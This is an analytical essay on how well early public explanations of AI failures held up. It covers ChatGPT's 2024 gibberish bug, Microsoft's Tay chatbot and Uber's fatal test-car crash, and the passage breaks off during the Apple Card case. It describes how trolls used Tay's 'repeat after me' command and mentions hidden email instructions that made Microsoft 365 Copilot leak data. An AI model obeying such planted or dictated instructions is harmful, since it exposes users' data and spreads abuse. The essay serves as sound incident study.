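# How well early public explanations of AI failures held up

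## What an explanation of an AI failure has to get right

Since 2016, AI systems in public use have failed visibly many times. Chatbots have insulted people, image generators have produced pictures that embarrassed their makers, and automated cars have hit pedestrians. Within days, users, journalists, researchers and the company itself propose causes, often before anyone has looked at the system's records. An *early explanation* is a public claim about the cause, made within about a week of the failure becoming widely known. Better evidence sometimes arrives months later, from an experiment or a *postmortem*, which is a written account of the causes by the company or an outside investigator. Comparing early explanations with this later evidence shows which kinds tend to be wrong.

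### An evening of nonsense

On the afternoon of 20 February 2024, Pacific time, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began to give answers that started sensibly and then turned into nonsense. A user in *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had asked ChatGPT whether sheer curtains can hang over blackout curtains. The reply opened with usable advice about double curtain rods, but several paragraphs later it included "A roll in wonder and command on ship." Andrew Griffin's *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (2024), published in The Independent the next day, collected more examples, including a recipe for sun-dried tomatoes with the instruction to "utilise as beloved".

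OpenAI had given no cause by then, so people guessed. The most technical guess, which Griffin reported without endorsing, was that someone had set the chatbot's "temperature" too high. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is broken again and it’s being even creepier than usual* traced the idea to paying users, and Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) said the magazine could not verify it. Other users wondered whether the model had collapsed or become sentient, according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours*. In *Forget hallucinations, ChatGPT has developed full blown dementia*, Cal Jeffrey of the technology site TechSpot guessed that the cause was a misplaced comma in the code.

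OpenAI published its account, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), about 25 hours after first acknowledging the problem. In a few short paragraphs, the company explained that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug into the step where the model picks its next word. In more technical terms, it wrote that "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations".

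That sentence needs unpacking, and readers at the time struggled with it. In *can someone explain to me what went wrong with chatgpt*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, one person asked what it meant, and a reply mistook the kernels for something like the core of an operating system. In this setting a kernel is a small program that does one piece of arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token it knows. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

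$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 5 and 1, the higher-scoring token is about 55 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, about 7 times as likely at 2, and less than 3 times as likely at 4. Because the model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, a high temperature lets many bad ones through. A faulty kernel can have the same effect without any change in temperature, because it gets the arithmetic wrong. In either case, the bad token becomes part of the text the model continues from, which makes later tokens more likely to be bad too. That would fit the curtain answer, which decayed gradually.

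The users who suspected the temperature were close to the right step but named the wrong fault, and they couldn't have known the difference from what they saw on their screens. Engineers with full records face a milder form of the same problem. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's internal incident files from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that one symptom regularly had several possible causes. Unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, defective code or misuse by the customer. They note that worn-out GPUs can produce gibberish.

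### The layers of a deployed chatbot

The cause of a failure can be in any of six parts, or *layers*, of a deployed system, and outsiders can observe some layers much better than others.

**User input** is whatever the person types or uploads, including the earlier turns of the conversation. People know exactly what they entered themselves, but a screenshot of someone else's conversation can leave out the turns that steered the model. An easy way to test whether earlier turns caused a failure is to repeat the request in a fresh conversation. Someone on OpenAI's forum did so on 20 February, and the new conversation also broke down within four prompts, so the cause was unlikely to be anything peculiar to the first one. On the same forum, the person with the curtains tried a much weaker test, asking ChatGPT where its answer had gone wrong, and got more gibberish. A fluent reply would have been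 little better as evidence, because a chatbot asked about its own breakdown generates a plausible answer without checking the logs of the machines it runs on.

**Retrieved text** is material, such as web pages, posts or emails, that a system fetches and gives to the model to work from. If the product shows its links, anyone can open them and check whether the answer repeats an error in the source. Outsiders can't check private material this way. In 2025 security researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the public advisories described the attack but left out records an investigator would need to explain why the assistant complied, including the email as the system received it and the model's intermediate reasoning.

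**The system prompt** is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Users sometimes get a chatbot to recite it, but the recitation may be incomplete or invented. It works better to compare the app with the API, an interface that lets programmers send requests directly to many models. Ezell and colleagues point out that these requests may carry no system prompt. A fault that appears in the app but not over the API therefore points to the prompt, or to something else that the app adds.

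**Training** includes a first pass over large amounts of text and then *post-training*, which shapes how the model behaves with users. Post-training often relies on a *reward signal*, a score that makes some responses more likely than others. Companies normally keep the data, the scores and the instructions to human raters private, so outsiders see the resulting model but almost none of the process. If the company still offers an older version, outsiders can put the same questions to both versions and estimate when a change occurred. If it has released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, researchers can train copies with and without a suspected cause of the failure.

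**Serving software** means the programs and hardware that run the finished model and deliver its answers. This is where OpenAI located the bug of February 2024. Outsiders can detect changes here by statistics:

- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method that uses the token probabilities some services return with their answers. It can pick up a change as small as a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to commercial models, return those probabilities.
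- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text that comes back. Its method searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model shifts the answers sharply, then keeps asking them.
- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a check on whether a service really runs the model it advertises, for models whose weights are public.

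These methods can show that something changed, but they are much less useful for identifying what changed, because new hardware, software and weights can all alter the output. Tracking a service over time also requires measurements from before the failure, which few people have.

**Company decisions** include what the company tested, who approved the release and which warnings they set aside. Outsiders can't check these by typing into a chatbot, but learn about them through investigations, court cases, leaks or the company's own admission. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI systems, uses aviation as its model because air-accident investigators almost always trace the organisational decisions behind a technical fault.

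### Three questions that get run together

People who ask why an AI system failed may be asking what triggered the failure at that particular time, why this kind of system can fail that way at all, or why the fault reached the public when the company could have found it first. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others. Ezell and colleagues draw a related distinction between factors that predispose a system to fail and conditions that precipitate the failure.

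OpenAI's note identifies the trigger as an optimisation released on 20 February. It only partly explains why the system was susceptible, saying that some kernels went wrong on some GPU configurations. It doesn't explain why OpenAI
 didn't catch the fault before release. The engineers may have tested the change on other configurations, but that is a guess. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) ended by asking whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat, and readers could not tell from the note.

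The Microsoft files suggest why such faults slip past automatic alarms. Humans reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues counted, against 13.7% for other cloud services. Many of the monitors were adaptations of tools for conventional software, which watch for errors and delays. A server that delivers fluent nonsense on time, with no error message, looks healthy to a monitor of that sort. (Nearly half of the services were also still in development or preview, which the researchers give as another reason.)

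Much early commentary that seems to compete addresses different questions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, wrote that day that he would not speculate on the cause because "we don't know". He then argued that such systems have never been stable and that nobody can engineer guarantees around them. That claim is about the systems' susceptibility to failure, so a bug in a kernel does not refute it. The bug does little to support it either, since conventional software has bugs too.

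### Four verdicts, and the evidence behind them

An early explanation is *confirmed* if later evidence supports the cause it names, on the question it addressed. It is *partly confirmed* if it identifies the right layer but the wrong mechanism, or one real cause among several. It is *contradicted* if the evidence supports a different cause and makes the one it names implausible. Everything else is *unresolved*, including cases where the later sources disagree.

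*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) offers a precedent for grading causes by confidence. It describes a scheme for labelling entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Pittaras and McGregor assumed that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, so annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". That figure includes labels for what the system was meant to do, which is nearly always known, so the share of "potential" labels among causes alone was presumably higher.

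On this scale, the temperature guess of February 2024 is partly confirmed. Jeffrey's comma explanation, taken to mean an ordinary programming mistake, is confirmed, although so loose a claim was hard to get wrong. The sentience theory is contradicted. Popular Science's closing remark that the real answers "often lie in the model's training data and underlying architecture" may be fair in general, but it is contradicted as an explanation of what happened that evening.

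Each of these verdicts is only as good as OpenAI's note, so the kind of evidence has to travel with the verdict. From strongest to weakest, the later evidence ranks as follows:

1. An independent investigation with access to the records. Investigators can read logs and change histories and question the people who took the decisions.
2. A controlled experiment, in which researchers alter one thing and see whether the failure appears. It can prove that a cause is sufficient, though not that it was at work on the day.
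3. A detailed company postmortem, with dates, mechanisms and enough specifics for someone to catch a mistake.
4. A bare company statement. OpenAI's note belongs here, at the upper end, because it does name a mechanism.
5. Informed inference from outside.

The order is a rule of thumb, because a careful experiment on the actual model can reveal more about a mechanism than an inquiry that never examined the model.

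Company postmortems are in the middle of the list even though companies usually have the best access to the evidence. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. A company can publish a true account of a software bug but leave out the decision to skip a test, and readers without the logs will not notice the omission. Using a postmortem as the standard for judging early explanations would also let the company grade its own early statements.

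Companies don't always know the cause of a failure either. Microsoft's engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the human-reported generative-AI incidents to another team, sometimes because the first team was the wrong one. They also often ended an incident before they understood it. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, but only 7.6% of the remedies were changes to code, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker measures, such as undoing the latest update. The fact that a failure has ended is therefore weak evidence that the company has explained it. OpenAI's status page went from "investigating" to "identified" in seven minutes, which may mean that the engineers understood the faulty arithmetic or only that they knew which update to withdraw.

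Regulators also allow time to establish the cause of a failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's template at first asks only for the "likely cause" and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. But these reporting duties would rarely apply to the failures that become famous. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure or violated rights, and California's SB 53 uses criteria such as catastrophic risk and loss of control. A chatbot that produces gibberish for an evening meets neither definition, so the company can choose what to tell the public.

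### What a tally can and cannot mean

Only famous failures leave enough of a record to compare explanations, and the resulting selection bias is hard to correct for. The AI Incident Database's February 2024 entry, *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs*, rests on five reports. A fault that a company fixes before anyone posts a screenshot leaves no entry and no early explanations. The Microsoft files show how different the causes can look when incidents aren't selected for fame. Infrastructure problems were the largest group of causes among the serious incidents, at 27.2%, followed by configuration at 24.5%, and none of the five main groups was a flaw in model training. But most of those incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output, so the shares cannot serve as base rates for the causes of strange chatbot output.

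Many famous cases also lack a full postmortem, so their verdicts are more likely to be "unresolved" or to depend on a company's word. The early explanations are themselves a selected sample, because reporters quote the vivid ones. One article may also contain several claims that deserve different verdicts. Nobody has a list of every explanation that people offered in the first week of every failure, so even if most of the early explanations in a set of famous cases turn out wrong, that doesn't establish how often early explanations of AI failures are wrong in general.

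## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a young American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Within a day it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. The usual explanation, that Tay learned racism from the people who talked to it, dates from the first day and has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests.

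### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first message, on the Wednesday morning, was "hellooooooo world!!!" *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft withdrew the bot sixteen hours after it began talking to people, and that it tweeted more than 93,000 times. That is roughly 100 tweets a minute, far too many for anyone to review as they went out.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, compiled the best timeline of the trolling on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He went through /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. Its first thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on the Wednesday, and for almost six hours users there sent the bot abuse more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would tweet whatever someone dictated if they first told it "repeat after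 me". Instructions appeared on the board five minutes later.

Microsoft soon began deleting the offensive tweets, so what survives is largely screenshots, many of them by the people who had provoked the bot.

Tay came back a week later, on 30 March, and failed in a different way. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described a bot stuck in a loop and talking to itself. It sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme, and kept repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest". Thomas speculated in a blog that someone had hacked the account. Microsoft told the broadcaster CNBC that it had reactivated the account by mistake. This contradicts the hacking theory, but only on the company's word.

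### What people blamed in the first week

Microsoft gave three accounts in two days. On Thursday it said of Tay in a statement, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). These are different causes, because learning changes a bot as people talk to it, whereas people can abuse a "commenting skill" on a bot that never changes.

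On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. "A coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay," he wrote. He accepted full responsibility for "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not describe the vulnerability.

Readers filled the gap with what they already believed. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* described the vulnerability as one that made Tay repeat vile statements. Durusau's *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability* (2016) suggested that the weakness was Tay's lack of understanding. BBC's *Tay* reported that Lee had made clear the bot's views were "a result of nurture, not nature".

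The experts TechRepublic asked mostly blamed Tay's learning from users. Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, said that a system designed to learn from its users "will become a reflection of their behavior". Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to "a parrot in a seedy bar picking up bad words". Neither mentioned the repeat command in the remarks the site published.

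Other people had already noticed the command. On Thursday Jesse Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, called it a "poorly conceived piece of programming" and treated learning as a separate part of the problem. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer went further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), arguing that trolls had dictated the offensive tweets word for word and that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning".

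A third set of critics focused more on Microsoft's preparation than on the mechanism. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, whose comments MIT Technology Review relayed, thought the company should have installed filters from the start to keep Tay from responding to words like "Holocaust". Thomas blamed poor quality assurance before release. He also pointed readers to a post titled "TayAndYou - toxic before human contact", which blamed the text Microsoft had used to build the bot.

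### Echoing, stored replies and learning

A chatbot like Tay can produce an offensive sentence in at least three ways. The simplest is echoing, where a rule makes the bot copy the user's words into its reply when it recognises a command. Echoing doesn't change the bot, so it doesn't affect how the bot responds to the next person.

The bot can also retrieve a stored reply. It holds a large collection $R$ of possible replies, gives each one a score $s(x, r)$ for how well it suits the user's message $x$, and sends the reply with the highest score:

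$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} s(x, r)$$

A stored reply may have blanks that the software fills with words from the message. If the stored replies contain offensive material, or the scoring is crude, the software can produce an offensive reply even if no troll has ever interacted with it.

Learning from users means that conversations change $R$ or $s$ themselves. The bot might add users' sentences to its collection or adjust the numbers in its scoring model. In a bot that composes sentences word by word, the conversations would change the model that composes them. One person's abuse can show up later in a conversation with somebody else only if the bot learns from users.

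Neff and Nagy describe Tay mainly as a retrieval system. Tay drew on the technology of XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular chatbot in China, and both bots could store and search past "conversation scenarios" and rank the possible answers. The head of the XiaoIce team had boasted that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop", so some kind of learning was part of the design. But it is unclear whether Tay could learn quickly enough to have picked up its racism from trolls. It would have had to absorb their language and reuse it with other people within sixteen hours.

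People most often cited Microsoft's slogan, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as evidence for this. The blogger Neville Hobson called it a clue to what had gone wrong, but the version he quoted continues, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". A developer's similar remark to BuzzFeed, which Walker quoted, was also about how Tay "can speak to you". According to Liu (2017), in *The Accountability of AI*, Tay kept users' nicknames, favourite foods and postcodes for this kind of personalization. Remembering one person's favourite food is very different from picking up that person's opinions and repeating them to strangers.

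Some of Tay's tweets can be sorted by likely cause because the message before them is known. Neff and Nagy describe a user asking Tay to repeat the "fourteen words", a neo-Nazi slogan, and Liu describes another who got it to repeat Donald Trump's lines about a border wall. Echoing the user is enough to explain both.

It can't explain the following replies:

- Asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji, as New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts.
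- Asked which races were the worst, it named two, according to TriplePundit.
- Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".
- A reporter for MIT Technology Review, who had done little to provoke it, got a crude sentence about Taylor Swift and rape.

Stored replies could account for all four. The reporter's own message had mentioned Swift, and the question about Gervais contained his name, so Tay could have inserted each name into a stock sentence. Paul Ford, on his site Ftrain, described Tay as working in roughly this way, although he too was guessing. "It was made up" is a harmless answer to many questions about whether something happened, and a program that had no information about what the Holocaust was might well select it. Tay could also have learned these replies from trolls. To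 test which explanation was right, someone would have had to ask Tay the same questions several times before and after the trolling, from an account that took no part in it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Famous tweets such as "Hitler was right i hate the jews" mostly circulated without the message that came before them. Ottenheimer argued that trolls dictated a sentence to Tay and then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that the bot seemed to be speaking for itself. He said he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause, but he posted only what he called a "small non-random sample". He also quoted The Verge, which had searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, as reaching the same conclusion. The Verge did find that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but Ottenheimer's quotation leaves out a qualification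 that Thomas included in his summary of the article: "some of its weirder utterances have come out unprompted".

The "repeat after me" explanation is therefore partly confirmed, because the command caused many of the worst tweets but not all. The Gervais exchange, which Thomas recovered from Google's cache, contradicts Ottenheimer's stronger claim that every objectionable tweet began with the command.

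Thomas's blog also has the most useful evidence on learning. He first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and that Tay had repeated them in later conversations. At 5:25 that afternoon he added, "I now think that the previous paragraph is wrong." He had searched for cases of such reuse and found none. A few hours of searching, with tweets already disappearing, can't rule out reuse, but the result is some evidence against it because he had just published the theory and was looking for support.

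Chatbots can learn racism from their users. Thomas reproduced a comment from the developer of another chatbot, which had turned "casually racist" a day or two after activation. That developer read the logs and traced the problem to one vitriolic user. Only Microsoft could do the same for Tay. For the tweets that users are known to have dictated, the evidence contradicts both the claim that Tay learned its racism from trolls and the rival claim that it was toxic from the start. Both claims remain unresolved for the other tweets.

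### The ALICE hypothesis

Thomas wanted to know why Tay had the command at all. One of his readers remembered that chatroom users in the late 1990s had abused similar features in bots written in AIML, a simple language for rules that pair a pattern in the user's message with a template for the answer. Thomas followed the tip and looked at ALICE, a free chatbot that uses AIML. On 26 March he set out his findings in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). He had found a public copy of ALICE's rules, derived from a 2001 version, with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and he had tried both phrases on a version of ALICE running online. He inferred that Tay used ALICE or a similar library and that Microsoft had failed to remove an old rule.

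The ALICE rules don't match Tay's behavior well. When Thomas typed "repeat this" followed by some words, ALICE repeated them. But the phrase that worked on Tay was "repeat after me", and ALICE replied to that with three dots. The copy of the rules had a longer reply, which told the user to have a conversation and stop playing word games. According to Ottenheimer, Tay first replied "I will do my best" and then copied the user's next message. Neither of the ALICE rules that Thomas found does this. Someone at Microsoft might have adapted an ALICE rule, but the idea is simple enough that a programmer could have written one from scratch.

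Thomas had shown that the command existed and roughly when the trolls found it. He had also shown that Tay gave a set response on at least one touchy subject, the Gamergate harassment campaign. He was only guessing that the command was left over from ALICE or, as he had first suggested, from the early stages of Tay's own development. He wrote that he had no access to Tay's code or test results, and that he hoped someone would produce contrary evidence if he was wrong. In a later blog post, Ottenheimer dropped this caution and presented Thomas's work as "scientific proof". The ALICE hypothesis is unresolved, and the little evidence there is leans against it.

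### What Microsoft disclosed later

Microsoft seems never to have published a technical postmortem. Lee came closest in his post, but he didn't name a mechanism. The instructions on 4chan partly confirm his claim of a coordinated attack, since they show people sharing a method. But the claim doesn't cover the replies Tay gave without being attacked, such as the one to the reporter.

Lee's admission of an oversight also supports the critics of Microsoft's preparation. He said that his team had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, and it had clearly made some preparations. The Gamergate response shows this, and *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), a Harvard student case study, points out that Tay also avoided discussing the killing of Eric Garner, a Black man, by New York police. The developers had apparently not thought of the Holocaust. The complaint about testing and filters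 is confirmed as an explanation of why the fault reached the public, though it was a fairly safe complaint to make, because a filter on the output could have caught many of these tweets whether Tay had copied, retrieved or learned them.

An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft and to have left over the direction of the project. The commenter wrote that "Tay is a search engine" with no AI involved. This is consistent with Neff and Nagy's account of stored and ranked replies, but the commenter offered no proof.

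In October 2020 Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE released a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, which Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* is a copy of the catalogue's case studies. According to the one called "Tay Poisoning", Tay used its conversations as training data, and Twitter users coordinated to poison them. The sourcing suggests that this isn't the missing explanation from Microsoft, even though the company helped release the catalogue. The entries about attacks on Microsoft's own Azure services name the company as the party that reported them, but the Tay entry names nobody and cites only Lee's post and a magazine article. Lee's description of the attack doesn't mention training data.

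The 2020 entry also omits "repeat after me". According to a later version, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, trolls used the command to poison Tay's data, and Tay then repeated their language unprompted to "innocent users". Thomas had published and withdrawn essentially the same theory in 2016.

### How learning became the standard account

Scholars adopted the learning explanation early. Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets about Tay and found that people saw the bot either as a victim of human nastiness or as a threat. Although they said they were not trying to explain how Tay worked, they wrote that "Tay's learning algorithms replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter". They also observed that similar code had behaved well in China, which suggests that the users mattered. But this comparison can't show whether Tay learned from users or only echoed them, because both require hostile users.

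Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky based an ethical argument on the same story in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They define "learning software" as software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and argue that developers who expose it to the public have an additional burden of care. If Tay mostly echoed people, its worst tweets are poor examples of learning software, although a developer might owe the public the same care with a bot that repeats whatever people tell it.

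Many later accounts left out the "repeat after me" command. The Harvard case study attributes Tay's remarks to what it had learned from others and never mentions the command. Deloitte's *Adversarial AI* describes trolls using data poisoning to "retrain" the bot. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists Tay first among its real-world cases of data poisoning. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter in a book on security, does mention the command but counts it among the first vulnerabilities specific to language models, though a rule that copies text needs no language model. How the failure is labeled matters for prevention, because screening the training data would not have stopped a user from dictating a slogan to Tay.

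## Four failures examined by people with access to the records, 2018 to 2023

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have examined Tay's logs, so much of that case is still guesswork. People with access to the records or the software did examine four other well-known failures. Federal investigators read the data from Uber's fatal test-car crash, and a state regulator obtained the lending records behind the Apple Card. Twitter's own researchers experimented on the software that cropped users' photos, and two firms hired by Cruise went through the records of a robotaxi crash. None of these systems was a chatbot, but people explained the failures just as quickly, and the later evidence is good enough to check most of their explanations.

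### Uber's test car in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A vehicle operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

The next day, after seeing footage from the car, the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was likely not at fault (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*). She said any driver, human or automated, would have struggled to avoid Herzberg because "she came from the shadows right into the roadway" (KTAR, 2018, *Police*). The operator had described it to police as "like a flash" (Autoblog, 2018). Phoenix New Times later criticized Moir for giving her view when her department had only just begun its investigation.

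Police released the video on 21 March, and several experts who watched it disagreed with her. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the Associated Press that Herzberg "did not come out of nowhere". CBS News carried his view that the car's radar and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) should have detected Herzberg and classified her as a human. Stanford CIS's *Experts say self-driving Uber should've spotted pedestrian in deadly crash* reported that he suspected both the automated system and the safety driver had failed. Todd Humphreys blamed "a serious failure of the Uber perception system" in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Video Shows Moments Before Uber Robot Car Rammed Into Pedestrian*. A Guardian report, reproduced as Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Crash Shows ‘Catastrophic Failure’ Of Self-Driving Technology, Experts Say*,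 cited another expert who could not understand why the lidar had missed Herzberg. Hughes (2018), in *Lidar Supplier Velodyne ‘Baffled’ at Fatal Uber Crash*, reported that the president of Velodyne, which made the lidar, insisted it should have detected her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the sensors had not missed Herzberg. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the end. But it kept changing its classification of her:

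| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
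| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a "goal" suited to its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the earlier positions. Estimating speed and direction takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. If a label lasted long enough, it treated her as travelling along the lane like other traffic. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had steadily classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

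The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The system gave the operator no warning during the delay. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within Uber's limits on braking, so the design called for an alert and a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

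A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests how much the delay mattered. With constant braking $a$ over a distance $d$, a car that starts at speed $v$ arrives at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$$

The car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking immediately at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped much less than recognising her earlier. When Uber later replayed the crash with improved software, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time.

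The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

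The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the spot where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause.

It also linked the distraction to Uber's decisions. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars about five months earlier. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Nobody seems to have checked this operator's recordings before the crash. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked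 experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* had asked early on how closely Uber monitored its driver, which turned out to be one of the best questions raised that week.

The investigators' findings contradict Moir's claim that the crash was nearly unavoidable. She relied on a video in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found it considerably brighter than it looked in the recording. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test was generous because the officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for. The NTSB also used the curve of the road and the positions of the car and Herzberg to estimate that an attentive driver would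 have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. Zachary Moore, a forensic engineer, had reached a similar conclusion within days from the video alone. In an article published by AJOT, he estimated that a typical driver would have stopped about eight feet short of her.

By law, the NTSB does not decide whether Uber was legally at fault. It did count Herzberg's behaviour among the contributing factors, because she crossed in front of an approaching car, away from a crosswalk, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. In the first days after the crash, Autoblog reported that the car was travelling at 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, but the limit was 45 mph.

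The software detected her but failed to classify her and to predict her path. This contradicts the theory that the lidar missed her and partly confirms Humphreys's broader diagnosis of a perception failure. Smith correctly suspected that several things had failed at once. He had also warned that the video might not show everything.

### The Apple Card, November 2019

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known software developer, called Apple's new credit card a "sexist program" on Twitter. He and his wife, Jamie, filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses generally share ownership of what either earns during the marriage. But the card gave him 20 times her $57.24 credit limit, according to Wieczner and Morris (2019). *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) reported that she had the higher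 credit score. When the couple complained, Apple's representatives attributed the difference to the algorithm. Then Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that his own limit was ten times his wife's.

Hansson wrote that what mattered was what the algorithm did: "And what it does is discriminate." He did not accuse anyone of bad intentions. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and set the limits, replied that it looked at each person's own income and creditworthiness and did not base decisions on gender.

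RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) described the couple's case as a "mini-audit" of the algorithm, in which the same assets went in and different credit limits came out. But such an audit has to hold constant every factor the lender uses, so that only sex differs, and spouses who share a bank account can have very different credit histories. Within about a week, Tsai (2019) objected in *Apple Card's Outsourced Algorithm* that Hansson was extrapolating from "two data points that are not independent" and that there might be a reasonable explanation or a simple bug. Tsai still thought it worth asking whether the algorithm was fair overall.

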